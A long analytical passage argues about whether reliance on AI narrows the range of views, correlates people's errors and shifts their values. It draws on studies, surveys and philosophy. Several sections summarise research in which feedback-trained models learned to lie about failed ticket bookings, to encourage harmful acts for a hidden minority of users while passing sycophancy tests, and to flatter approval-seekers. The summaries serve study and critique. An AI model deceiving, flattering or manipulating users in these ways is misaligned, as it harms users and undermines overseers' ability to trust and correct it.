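Relying on a better adviser usually improves decisions. Most people cannot check their doctor's reasoning, and their health would suffer if they insisted on doing so. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational. They also cite earlier research showing that people tend to move only about a third of the way towards other people's advice, when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

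AI may already be good enough to advise on some expert work. In a study by Serafin Grundl, described in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), AI agents and human economists analysed the same problems of cause and effect. Their typical estimates were similar, but the humans produced more extreme ones. AI reviewers also ranked the humans' work below that of all three AI systems, though this ranking would be more convincing if human reviewers had agreed.

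Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly and an AI system reads 90% correctly. Each scan is either healthy or not, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 26% of scans, and the AI will be right in about 69% of those disagreements (0.18/0.26). If she has to choose between the two readings, she should go with the AI's, which raises her accuracy from 80% to 90% but means discarding her own correct reading on 8% of scans.

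She could do even better by forming her own view first and ordering a further test whenever she and the AI disagreed. If the test were always right, the only remaining mistakes would be on the 2% of scans that both had misread (0.2 × 0.1), and accuracy would rise to 98%. This works only while she can still read scans herself. If she copied the AI's answer every time, or had learned to make the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and she wouldn't know which scans to test further.

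People who doubt that AI will damage judgement often compare it with calculators and satellite navigation. These tools probably left many people worse at mental arithmetic or finding their way, but society can still count and travel. Relying on them did little harm because mistakes were easy to see, other sources were independent, and enough people could still check. A driver sent to the wrong town finds out quickly, and she can look at road signs or ask someone who did not use the same system. Schools still teach arithmetic, and engineers still know how calculators work.

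AI advice only sometimes meets these conditions. Programmers often discover within minutes that an AI system's code does not run. By contrast, in *Project Deal*, an Anthropic experiment, AI agents bought and sold items for the company's staff without consulting them during the bargaining. People whose agent used a weaker model got noticeably worse prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that they still rated their deals as almost exactly as fair as people with the stronger model did (4.06 and 4.05 on the same scale). Of the 28 participants who used both models in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with the weaker one.

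Decisions about whether an AI model is safe are closer to the bargaining case. A hospital that follows AI advice on scans will eventually learn from biopsies and later illnesses how often the advice was wrong, but a regulator that approves a misaligned model may get no evidence of its mistake until the model does harm. The regulator's staff might also need the same model's help to investigate.

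## Does AI narrow the range of views that societies need to correct mistakes?

A regulator that has approved a faulty AI model could still learn of the fault from a rival company, a journalist or an engineer who has just resigned, but only if some of them have not made the same mistake as the regulator's staff. The argument's third premise, that large numbers of people go wrong in the same way at the same time, therefore depends on how much independent disagreement remains.

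### Why people need disagreement to find mistakes

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is a classic defence of dissent. He thought that human opinion was mostly reasonable only because people can correct their errors through discussion and experience together. Experience alone is not enough, because "very few facts are able to tell their own story". For example, if patients fall ill after taking a new drug, somebody has to suggest that the drug is the cause, and others have to be free to suggest another cause.

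Mill gave four reasons for tolerating dissent. A silenced opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if the accepted opinion is completely true, people who never hear anyone challenge it will hold it as a prejudice, with little idea of the reasons for it. They may also forget what it means and merely repeat it.

Mill worried about governments and majorities that silence people. AI could have a similar effect even if everyone remained free to speak, if hardly anyone came across the objections. His account also suggests why an early loss of judgement would be hard to reverse. Before AI has done any material harm, people have little experience to learn from, so they have to rely almost entirely on discussion to correct their mistakes.

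In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to expect large groups to judge well. His jury theorem applies to a majority vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that voters are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong too. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

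Real voters are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even people who vote in secret and never talk to each other may have relied on the same evidence. If a lying witness fools one juror, he has probably fooled others too. Adding more people to such a group cannot make it more accurate than its shared evidence allows. Suppose everyone relies on the same AI summaries, and the summaries mislead most readers on one question in ten. The majority will get those questions wrong, so its accuracy cannot rise above 90%.

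### What correlated errors cost

We can calculate this cost for numerical estimates. Imagine that *n* residents each estimate the cost of a new bridge, and the council takes the average. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error, which measures how far estimates typically fall from the truth, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average's error is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. If *m* people made independent estimates, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

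*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, this is 1,000/10.99, or about 91. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 1,000/100.9, or about 10.

| People | Effective number at ρ = 0.01 | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

Adding people soon stops helping, because averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person. If the residents all read an article that left out the price of the land, their estimates may share that error, and adding a thousand more people who read it won't remove it. As *n* grows, the effective number of independent estimates approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between people's errors. That limit is 100 when the correlation is 0.01 and 10 when it is 0.1.

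A little copying is enough to produce correlations of this size. Suppose each person copies the same AI system's estimate with probability *q*, and otherwise makes an independent estimate that is just as accurate. Two people's errors are then related only when both copy, so the correlation between their errors is ρ = *q*². Copying one time in ten gives a correlation of 0.01, and copying one time in three gives about 0.11.

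The analysts in Anthropic's trial went along with their AI agent as often as if it had determined 72% of their choices. If a thousand experts relied that heavily on one system, their combined views would be only about as informative as those of two independent experts (0.72² ≈ 0.52, and 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9). This did not happen in the trial, because coin tosses gave the analysts agents with different leanings. But a commercial model might well lean the same way for most of its users.

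### Does diversity beat ability?

Condorcet's theorem is about voting, but people also correct mistakes by working on a problem together. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, found that a randomly selected team could do better than a team of the best individual performers. They suggested that the best performers tend to be alike, so they gain less from working together.

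Their evidence included a simulation, which Thompson describes and repeats in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Problem solvers search for the highest of 2,000 points, whose heights are random. Each solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. The solver 3, 8, 15 looks three points ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then looks eight points ahead, then fifteen, and keeps going until none of the three steps takes it higher. A group of ten random solvers did better than a group of the ten best.

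Hong and Page also offered a theorem. Thompson, a mathematician, corrected an error in it and considered the corrected version trivial. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck when working alone, but that another solver can always make progress from that point. A group that contains every kind of solver will therefore always succeed, so it beats many copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck in the same places.

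Thompson also ran the simulation with teams whose members were chosen to be as different from one another as possible. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, so she credited the random teams' success to randomness rather than diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejected her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but agreed that her point about randomness was valuable.

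*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated Hong and Page's work and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show when. Experiments with people have also given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that one study confirmed the prediction when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people tried to solve a statistical problem.

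The Hong–Page result therefore can't show that a society with more varied views will generally reason better. The argument about AI needs only the weaker claim that people with different sources and methods tend to miss different things. If nobody in a group understands how to test an AI model, though, varied opinions will not help them much.

### How alike are the answers that AI gives?

Epistemic diversity is the variety of claims, sources and viewpoints that people meet and hold. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of claims in AI responses. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including historical events from 12 countries and general ideas such as democracy, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

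The variety score comes from a measure that ecologists use to count species. A model whose claims are spread evenly over four meanings scores 4. If 85% of its claims have one meaning and the other three have 5% each, it scores only about 1.8, because most people will hear the same thing. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. GPT-5's answers were therefore about 16% less varied than the search results. This probably understates the gap, because the method could not capture the full variety of the search results.

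More encouragingly, variety increased substantially over about three years in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Models also gave more varied answers when they could consult web pages. But larger models tended to give less varied answers than smaller ones. And for five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues checked against Wikipedia, the models' claims matched the English pages significantly better than the local-language pages.

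These scores describe what a whole population might come across. One person who asks a chatbot once gets one answer, and few people who search read 40 pages. The scores also include false claims, so a more varied source is not necessarily a better one.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported much greater uniformity in answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success.

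Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Jiang and colleagues had compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests. Two poems about the sea will score as more similar than a poem and a recipe. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

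The critics' data still showed a lot of repetition. About 80% of their 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river, although time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Neither team collected human answers, and many people might have said "river" too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt could make a model's answers more varied. This helps users who want alternatives, but people who don't know an answer has left something out may not think to ask for them.

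### Do the people who use AI come to agree?

Even if AI systems give similar answers, their users may not end up with similar opinions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six leading models, most about policy proposals and a control group about travel. They compared the results with deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, randomly sampled citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then give their opinions again.

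The chats did not make people's views more alike. The spread of their views (standard deviation) rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the deliberative polls, the spread had fallen by 0.13. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chats hardly changed it.

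However, the spread of views is a poor test for correlated errors. If an assistant moves everyone one point in the wrong direction, their views remain just as spread out, but the average is a point further from the truth. The six models, from six different companies, affected people's views in very similar ways. This could mean that they share a bias, or that they all gave people the same good reasons. The average shifts broadly resembled those in the deliberative polls, which is some evidence that the models gave good reasons.

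*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) tracked how opinions spread through groups of people, AI systems or both. The all-human group ended with the most varied opinions. In the mixed group, opinions seemed to converge faster, and negative ones disappeared. But the researchers ran the all-human and mixed groups only once each, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

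Sycophantic chatbots could preserve differences of opinion by agreeing with everyone. But *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people resisted an opposing view less when it came from a chatbot, because they thought the chatbot was less biased than a human. That could make people more open to correction, or lead them all to adopt the chatbot's view.

### Shared sources before AI

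Some convergence of views is useful. Residents who disagree about where to build a flood barrier will have a better discussion if they all have the same accurate map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar effect of deliberation, in which people who share their sources become more alike, but each also gains a wider range of sources. An AI assistant that gave all its users the best arguments on every side could have the same effect. But if the map is wrong, everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake, so someone still has to check it against the ground.

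Even before chatbots, people's sources were far from independent. Google has dominated search in most countries for two decades, and newspapers in different towns print the same agency reports. AI may therefore replace one shared source with another. But a search engine lists pages by different authors, who may contradict each other, whereas a chatbot usually combines its sources into a single answer, so the reader is less likely to notice where they disagree. Wright and colleagues' results suggest that the loss in the range of views is real but moderate for the best model they tested, at least if people ask about a topic in many different ways.

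Competition between AI companies may help too. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, someone who consulted both GPT-5.2 and a more compliant rival might have noticed the contradiction. But a second model is a weaker check if it learned from the same material. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may train on similar data, or on text written by other companies' models, but could not confirm this because companies keep the details secret.

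### Who can still criticise AI?

A society could have lively arguments about everything else and still hear too little criticism of AI. The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that built it, and the company can punish them for speaking out. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out the next year and became famous, so the dispute probably drew attention to her criticisms. But it may also have discouraged colleagues from writing papers of their own, though there is no way to know how many went unwritten.

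OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms that May, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not enforce them. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many AI risks did not involve breaking the law. A California law signed in September 2025 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

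Critics outside the AI companies need money, and one of the largest funders of research on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. People who depend on the same donor may share assumptions, so their errors could be correlated even if each of them is honest. The funding does not show that anyone who receives it holds back criticism.

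Outside researchers also need data. Only Anthropic could have analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and only OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis. Both companies published results that reflected badly on their products, but outsiders cannot know what else they found. Researchers can avoid relying on company data by recruiting their own participants, as Hewitt and colleagues did with grants from non-profit organisations.

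AI systems might protect their makers from criticism, and there is at least one documented case. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Users found the instruction because Grok revealed its instructions when asked. If a company instead trained a model to defend the company, there would be no written instruction to find. Whether any company has done this on purpose is unknown.

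In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, 34 of the 65 proposals concerned chatbots, so it offers some evidence of how models influence opinions about AI. Participants' answers to these changed by 1.30 points on average, compared with 0.94 points for the proposals on American politics. This is consistent with people having less settled opinions about AI, although some of the change may come from people answering inconsistently. On average, their views moved in much the same way as in a deliberative poll from 2023, which is mildly reassuring. But these proposals were about how chatbots should behave, such as how human they should seem, and the results may not carry over to the question of whether a company should be allowed to release a dangerous model.

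Automated monitoring could discourage critics more directly. Chinese social media companies already use software to remove posts on forbidden subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. People often get round such filters with puns and code words. Language models could make this harder, because they can recognise what a post means even if it contains no banned word. A government that depended on AI could use them to look for people organising against it, and a company could use them to search its employees' messages for signs of dissent. Both uses are conjecture when applied to criticism of AI. Such monitoring might silence critics without removing any posts, because people who expected to be watched would keep their doubts to themselves or pretend to agree.

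These pressures matter because societies sometimes correct their mistakes by listening to one well-informed person rather than by averaging many opinions. An engineer who has seen the test results may know something that a million other people do not, and she can change their minds by publishing it. Mill thought that mankind had no more right to silence one dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence mankind. If the engineer is free to speak and people take her seriously, a society could discover its mistake even when nearly everyone trusts AI. If she has signed away her right to discuss the results, the mistake could go unnoticed however varied people's opinions are.

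## Could AI change people's values so that they no longer want to resist?

The engineer can rescue a society by publishing her test results if its people would act once they knew the facts. She can do much less if they read the results and don't mind. The argument's second premise covers this case too, since AI could change what people care about, or how much they would give up to protect it, as well as what they believe.

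### Why human values might fail in new conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described this danger in a 2018 post, "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", collected in the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety*. He compared human values to machine-learning systems. An image classifier that reliably recognises buses may call one an ostrich after someone changes a few pixels. Engineers call such an image an adversarial example. Classifiers also make mistakes in conditions their training did not cover, such as snow. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. He thought people's sense of what is good probably works only in a small range of situations and may give almost random answers outside it.

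AI could cause such failures by accident. It might give people new powers faster than they can learn to use them well, or invent pleasures much harder to resist than today's video games. An assistant that experimented to find out what a user liked would in effect be searching for weak points in the user's values. Even when a user sincerely asked for help, the assistant might produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

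People might also use AI to change one another's values on purpose, and Dai thought attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new values, so AI can learn from what works. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to teach an AI to do that. Refusing to listen to anyone would block manipulation, but it would also stop people from learning that they were wrong.

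The possibility that AI could change people's values is a problem for any plan to make AI safe by making it do what its users want. Suppose an assistant has gradually convinced a man that his friends are tiresome, and he asks it to decline all their invitations. If it obeys, it counts as aligned, because it is doing what he now wants. Dai concluded that aligning AI with its users would be far from enough to make people and AI safe together.

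Some readers objected that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is so strange that their intuitions may mislead them. Reasoning has also worked well in conditions very different from those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said both can fail together, for example when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true. He suggested cults and Nazism as cases where human persuaders had already exploited such failures.

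The analogy between people and classifiers is limited. Researchers find adversarial images by trying huge numbers of small changes on the same classifier, which they can reset after each attempt. Nobody can do that to a person, but a company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users can learn a lot about what influences people in general.

### Training AI to win approval

A model trained on users' ratings can get higher ratings by giving better answers or by making its users easier to please. Suppose an honest assistant gets a thumbs-up in 70% of conversations. A second assistant spends its first 20 conversations encouraging the user to rely on it, and gets a thumbs-up in only 60% of those but 80% of later ones. Over 100 conversations, the honest assistant gets 70 thumbs-up and the second gets 76 (12 + 64). Training that counted all 100 conversations would favour the assistant that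 had changed its user. Training that scored each conversation separately would not credit the early encouragement for the later approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models soon learned to manipulate those users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, the assistant's attempt to book a ticket failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement.

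The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips.

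The models that Williams and colleagues trained exploited users who were already easy to please, rather than making users easier to please. The closest case involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then gave the assistant better ratings, so the model learned to leave out the dangers. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that this setting was unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which would give slow changes in the user more time to improve the ratings, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm significantly.

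In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can't tell which users want approval. They trained models with different shares of simulated users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, then showed the models 1,000 Reddit posts about quarrels. Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the writers whom the forum had blamed. That figure rose by 3–4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of approval-seekers.

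Asking for honesty barely helped. Among writers who were in the wrong, the model's support rose by 11 points for those who asked it to tell them directly if they were at fault, and by 13 points for those who made no request. When users' wishes were visible to the model during training, it mostly flattered those who wanted approval, much as Williams and colleagues had found. So a minority's hidden wish for approval can make an assistant more flattering to everyone, including people who ask for honesty. Standard tests also failed to detect this effect.

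Both experiments used small models and simulated users. They are good evidence that training on approval can teach an AI to exploit people, but they did not measure any real person's values. Real users may also resist more than simulated ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed AI's flattery, stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks.

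### Attachment to a model

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in the campaign's first days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work. OpenAI brought the model back within days.

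In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but this time the company went ahead. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement. The table shows the main reasons in the 22,879 posts that gave one. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts by reason, and each post could count under two.

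| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The paper suggests reading the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. Wu's figures suggest this is too simple, because many users complained that they had no say in the decision or that the replacement was worse, and people can reasonably make those complaints about any product they pay for.

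The campaigns still show how attachment could obstruct a decision about safety. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", but users fought to keep it. OpenAI could accept disappointing 0.1% of its users, but it would have found the decision much harder if a third of them had felt the same way.

Emotional use of AI is already common. A survey in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. Of this group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 37% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That 37% amounts to about one in ten American adults who use the internet.

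Most of these bonds seem fairly weak. In the same group, 59% preferred talking to friends or family and 11% preferred AI. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies had not shown true psychological attachment or addiction.

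So there is direct evidence that some people will campaign to keep a model they are attached to, but it is much less clear that attachment changes their other values. A woman who grows fond of a chatbot has one more thing she doesn't want to lose, but she may care about her family and freedom as much as before.

### Leaving moral judgements to AI

In the Elon survey, 53% of people who used AI socially or emotionally said they turned to it for advice on difficult situations with others. Seeking such advice is not wrong in itself, since people have always asked friends, parents and priests for it. But someone who adopts the AI's answer every time may lose the habit of deciding for herself what is right.

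In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues published an experiment in which 767 Americans judged whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT arguing either for or against the sacrifice. Their judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. Some of them must have been right, because the advice would often have matched what they already thought, but participants clearly underestimated its influence. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also had trouble recognising where their reasons had come from.

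The experiment tested single judgements about imaginary emergencies, so it can't show whether people's moral judgement gets worse from lack of use. Sharma and colleagues analysed Claude conversations and found severe potential for users to hand over their moral judgements in only about one in 2,100. People also make moral judgements all day without consulting anyone, such as whether to forgive a late friend or correct a bill that is too low, so they may lose the habit less easily than doctors who stop searching for growths unaided.

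AI advice may matter more on questions that people rarely face, such as whether governments should restrict AI. Someone who asks a chatbot that question is using a product made by a company that the restrictions would affect.

### Welcoming human replacement

Some people think that AI should replace humanity, or that it inevitably will and this is nothing to regret. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) calls this view successionism and explains why it might spread whether or not it is true. He argues that AI progress creates painful conflicts between people's beliefs, and that ideas which relieve these conflicts spread more easily.

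For example, an engineer who works on advanced AI may know the arguments that it could end human control, but also want to see herself as a good person. She could leave her job or decide that the risk is small. Or she could decide that her work is bringing better beings into the world, which would make her a hero. Kulveit expects other people to be drawn to similar beliefs because they are sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side, or are used to thinking of new technology as progress.

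Successionists can draw on many existing ideas, such as that humans are cruel or that preferring humans is like racism. Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as "mind children", which makes it seem natural for them to inherit the world.

AI systems could spread such ideas too. Kulveit argues that on sites without moderation, chatbot characters do best when they claim to be conscious and win people's sympathy. Companies have the opposite incentive and often instruct their assistants to deny being conscious. He thinks the overall effect is unclear.

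Of the four mechanisms, this one has the weakest evidence. Kulveit quotes several prominent people with successionist views but does not measure how common the views are or whether they are spreading. He says they are a less common response than thinking the risk is low. His explanation also doesn't show whether a particular person adopted the view for comfort or because she found the arguments convincing. He believes successionism is false and dangerous, so he may be too ready to accept a psychological explanation for it.

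Most people seem unlikely to come to welcome their own replacement because, as Kulveit notes, most want their children to inherit the future. But he expects the pressure on people's values to be strongest among those closest to AI development. If a few hundred leading researchers and executives stopped wanting to keep humans in control, the public's wishes might make little difference.

### Why a loss of will is hard to detect

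A change in values can't be tested against the facts in the way a laboratory can test a town's belief that its water is safe. Someone who has stopped caring whether humans make important decisions has not made a factual mistake, and she could fully understand how AI works.

Surveys would not show whether people's values had changed for good reasons. Suppose 30% of people say they would accept an AI judge, and ten years later 70% do. AI judges may have proved fair, so that people sensibly changed their minds, or years of relying on AI may have left people indifferent to who judges them. In both cases the figures would be the same, and most people would say they were content. Researchers would need to know how the change happened and whether people would approve of the process if they understood it. Even then, they would have to decide whether the new values were worse than the old ones, which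 is a philosophical question.

The people affected would also see no reason to complain. A man who suspects that his assistant has misled him about his pension can look up the rules. But if the assistant has gradually made him less interested in politics, he will probably just find politics boring. His old friends might notice the difference, unless they have changed in the same way.

### How quickly do values change?

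Sceptics can reply that deep values change slowly, and that none of the evidence above shows AI changing them. The experiments measured how models behave or how people judged a single case, and the surveys recorded habits and feelings at one moment. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) studied surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times over four years. On most subjects, people's answers moved up and down around a stable level instead of changing for good. If years of news, arguments and personal experience rarely produce lasting change in adults, chatbots may not either.

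This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon change most adults' values. But moral attitudes sometimes change within a generation. According to Gallup, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, too fast for the deaths of older people alone to explain.

People can also lose the will to resist without their deepest values changing. Many smokers value their health but keep smoking. Similarly, voters might still believe that humans should control AI, but refuse to give up an assistant they rely on for work and company. The GPT-4o campaigns fit this pattern better than a change in basic principles. This kind of loss might be easier to reverse, because people would still have their own reasons to act if resisting required less sacrifice.

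Children have fewer settled values to return to than adults do. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in several parts of the world, in which 33% said they had an AI companion. About 93% also had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of them still have someone else to learn from.

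## When is a change of values a loss, and when is it moral progress?

In 1780 slavery was legal in Britain's colonies, and most people in Britain gave it little thought. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law ending slavery in most of the colonies. Today almost everyone in Britain regards slavery as an atrocity. On an imaginary island, the rulers take over the schools and newspapers. Teachers tell children every day how much the rulers love them, neighbours report anyone who expresses doubt, and two generations later nearly all the islanders sincerely love their rulers. Most of us would call the change in Britain moral progress and the change on the island a loss, but it is hard to say why.

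A slaveholder in 1780 would have thought abolition a disaster, but modern Britons are glad of it. The islanders would likewise have been appalled to learn what their grandchildren would feel, though the grandchildren are glad of the change. Almost any change of values looks like a loss by the values people start with and like progress by the ones they end up with. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, the economist Robin Hanson said that a change of values usually ends a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be pleased. He asked how far we can trust those stories.

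Value corruption is a change in what people care about, caused by a process they would reject if they understood it. The island fits this definition only if "they" means the islanders before their schooling, because many of the grandchildren might learn how the schools worked and be grateful. To apply the definition, we need a standard for whose judgement counts, or some other way to tell loss from moral progress.

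### Asking people before or after the change

One standard is whether people would have approved of the change beforehand. The process has not yet influenced them at that point, so whoever wants to change them can't manufacture their approval. We respect earlier judgements like this in ordinary life. If a man gives a friend his car keys before drinking, the friend should keep them even if the man asks for them back at midnight. The island's schooling was wrong by this standard.

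But slaveholders would have vetoed abolition. The standard does better if we ask everyone, since enslaved people did not need new values to want their freedom, and they were the great majority in colonies such as Jamaica. Even then, most people of the time would have rejected many later improvements. Few Britons today would want their ancestors to have permanently fixed the country's views on women or religious minorities.

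Asking people to judge a change afterwards takes account of what they have learned from it. Someone who dreaded moving abroad and is now happy there knows more about the move than she did before she left. Abolition easily passes this test, but so does the island's schooling. Worse, more thorough indoctrination passes more easily, because fewer people are left to object.

### What people would want if they thought it through

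A person can also be wrong about what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but would not help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, limits the proposal to developers who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated goal.

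The standard's great advantage is that it gives plausible answers in both cases. A slaveholder who believed that Africans suffered less than Europeans was mistaken about a fact. He might also have held principles, such as loving his neighbour, that he would have applied to enslaved people if he had been honest with himself about his financial interests. The islanders might stop loving their rulers if they could read what the rulers had hidden.

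Yudkowsky saw that extrapolation could go too far. He wanted the AI to consider how unpredictable the result was, how much people's wishes contradicted each other, and how hard it would be to explain the result to them. He also wanted it to heed warnings more readily than positive instructions. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes.

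The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has questioned whether there is a single answer to what someone would want after ideal reflection. A robot might have its goal written in one place, so engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that its goal had stayed the same. People have a jumble of conflicting desires and habits, which reflection has to turn into a consistent set of values. Different ways of reflecting could produce different values, and we have no original set to compare them with.

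Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light around. It admits that it can't explain why to the present Carlsmith, who would rather have happy puppies. It may have discovered something precious or gone mad. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns nearly all its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it can't easily say whether ideal reflection should include reading it.

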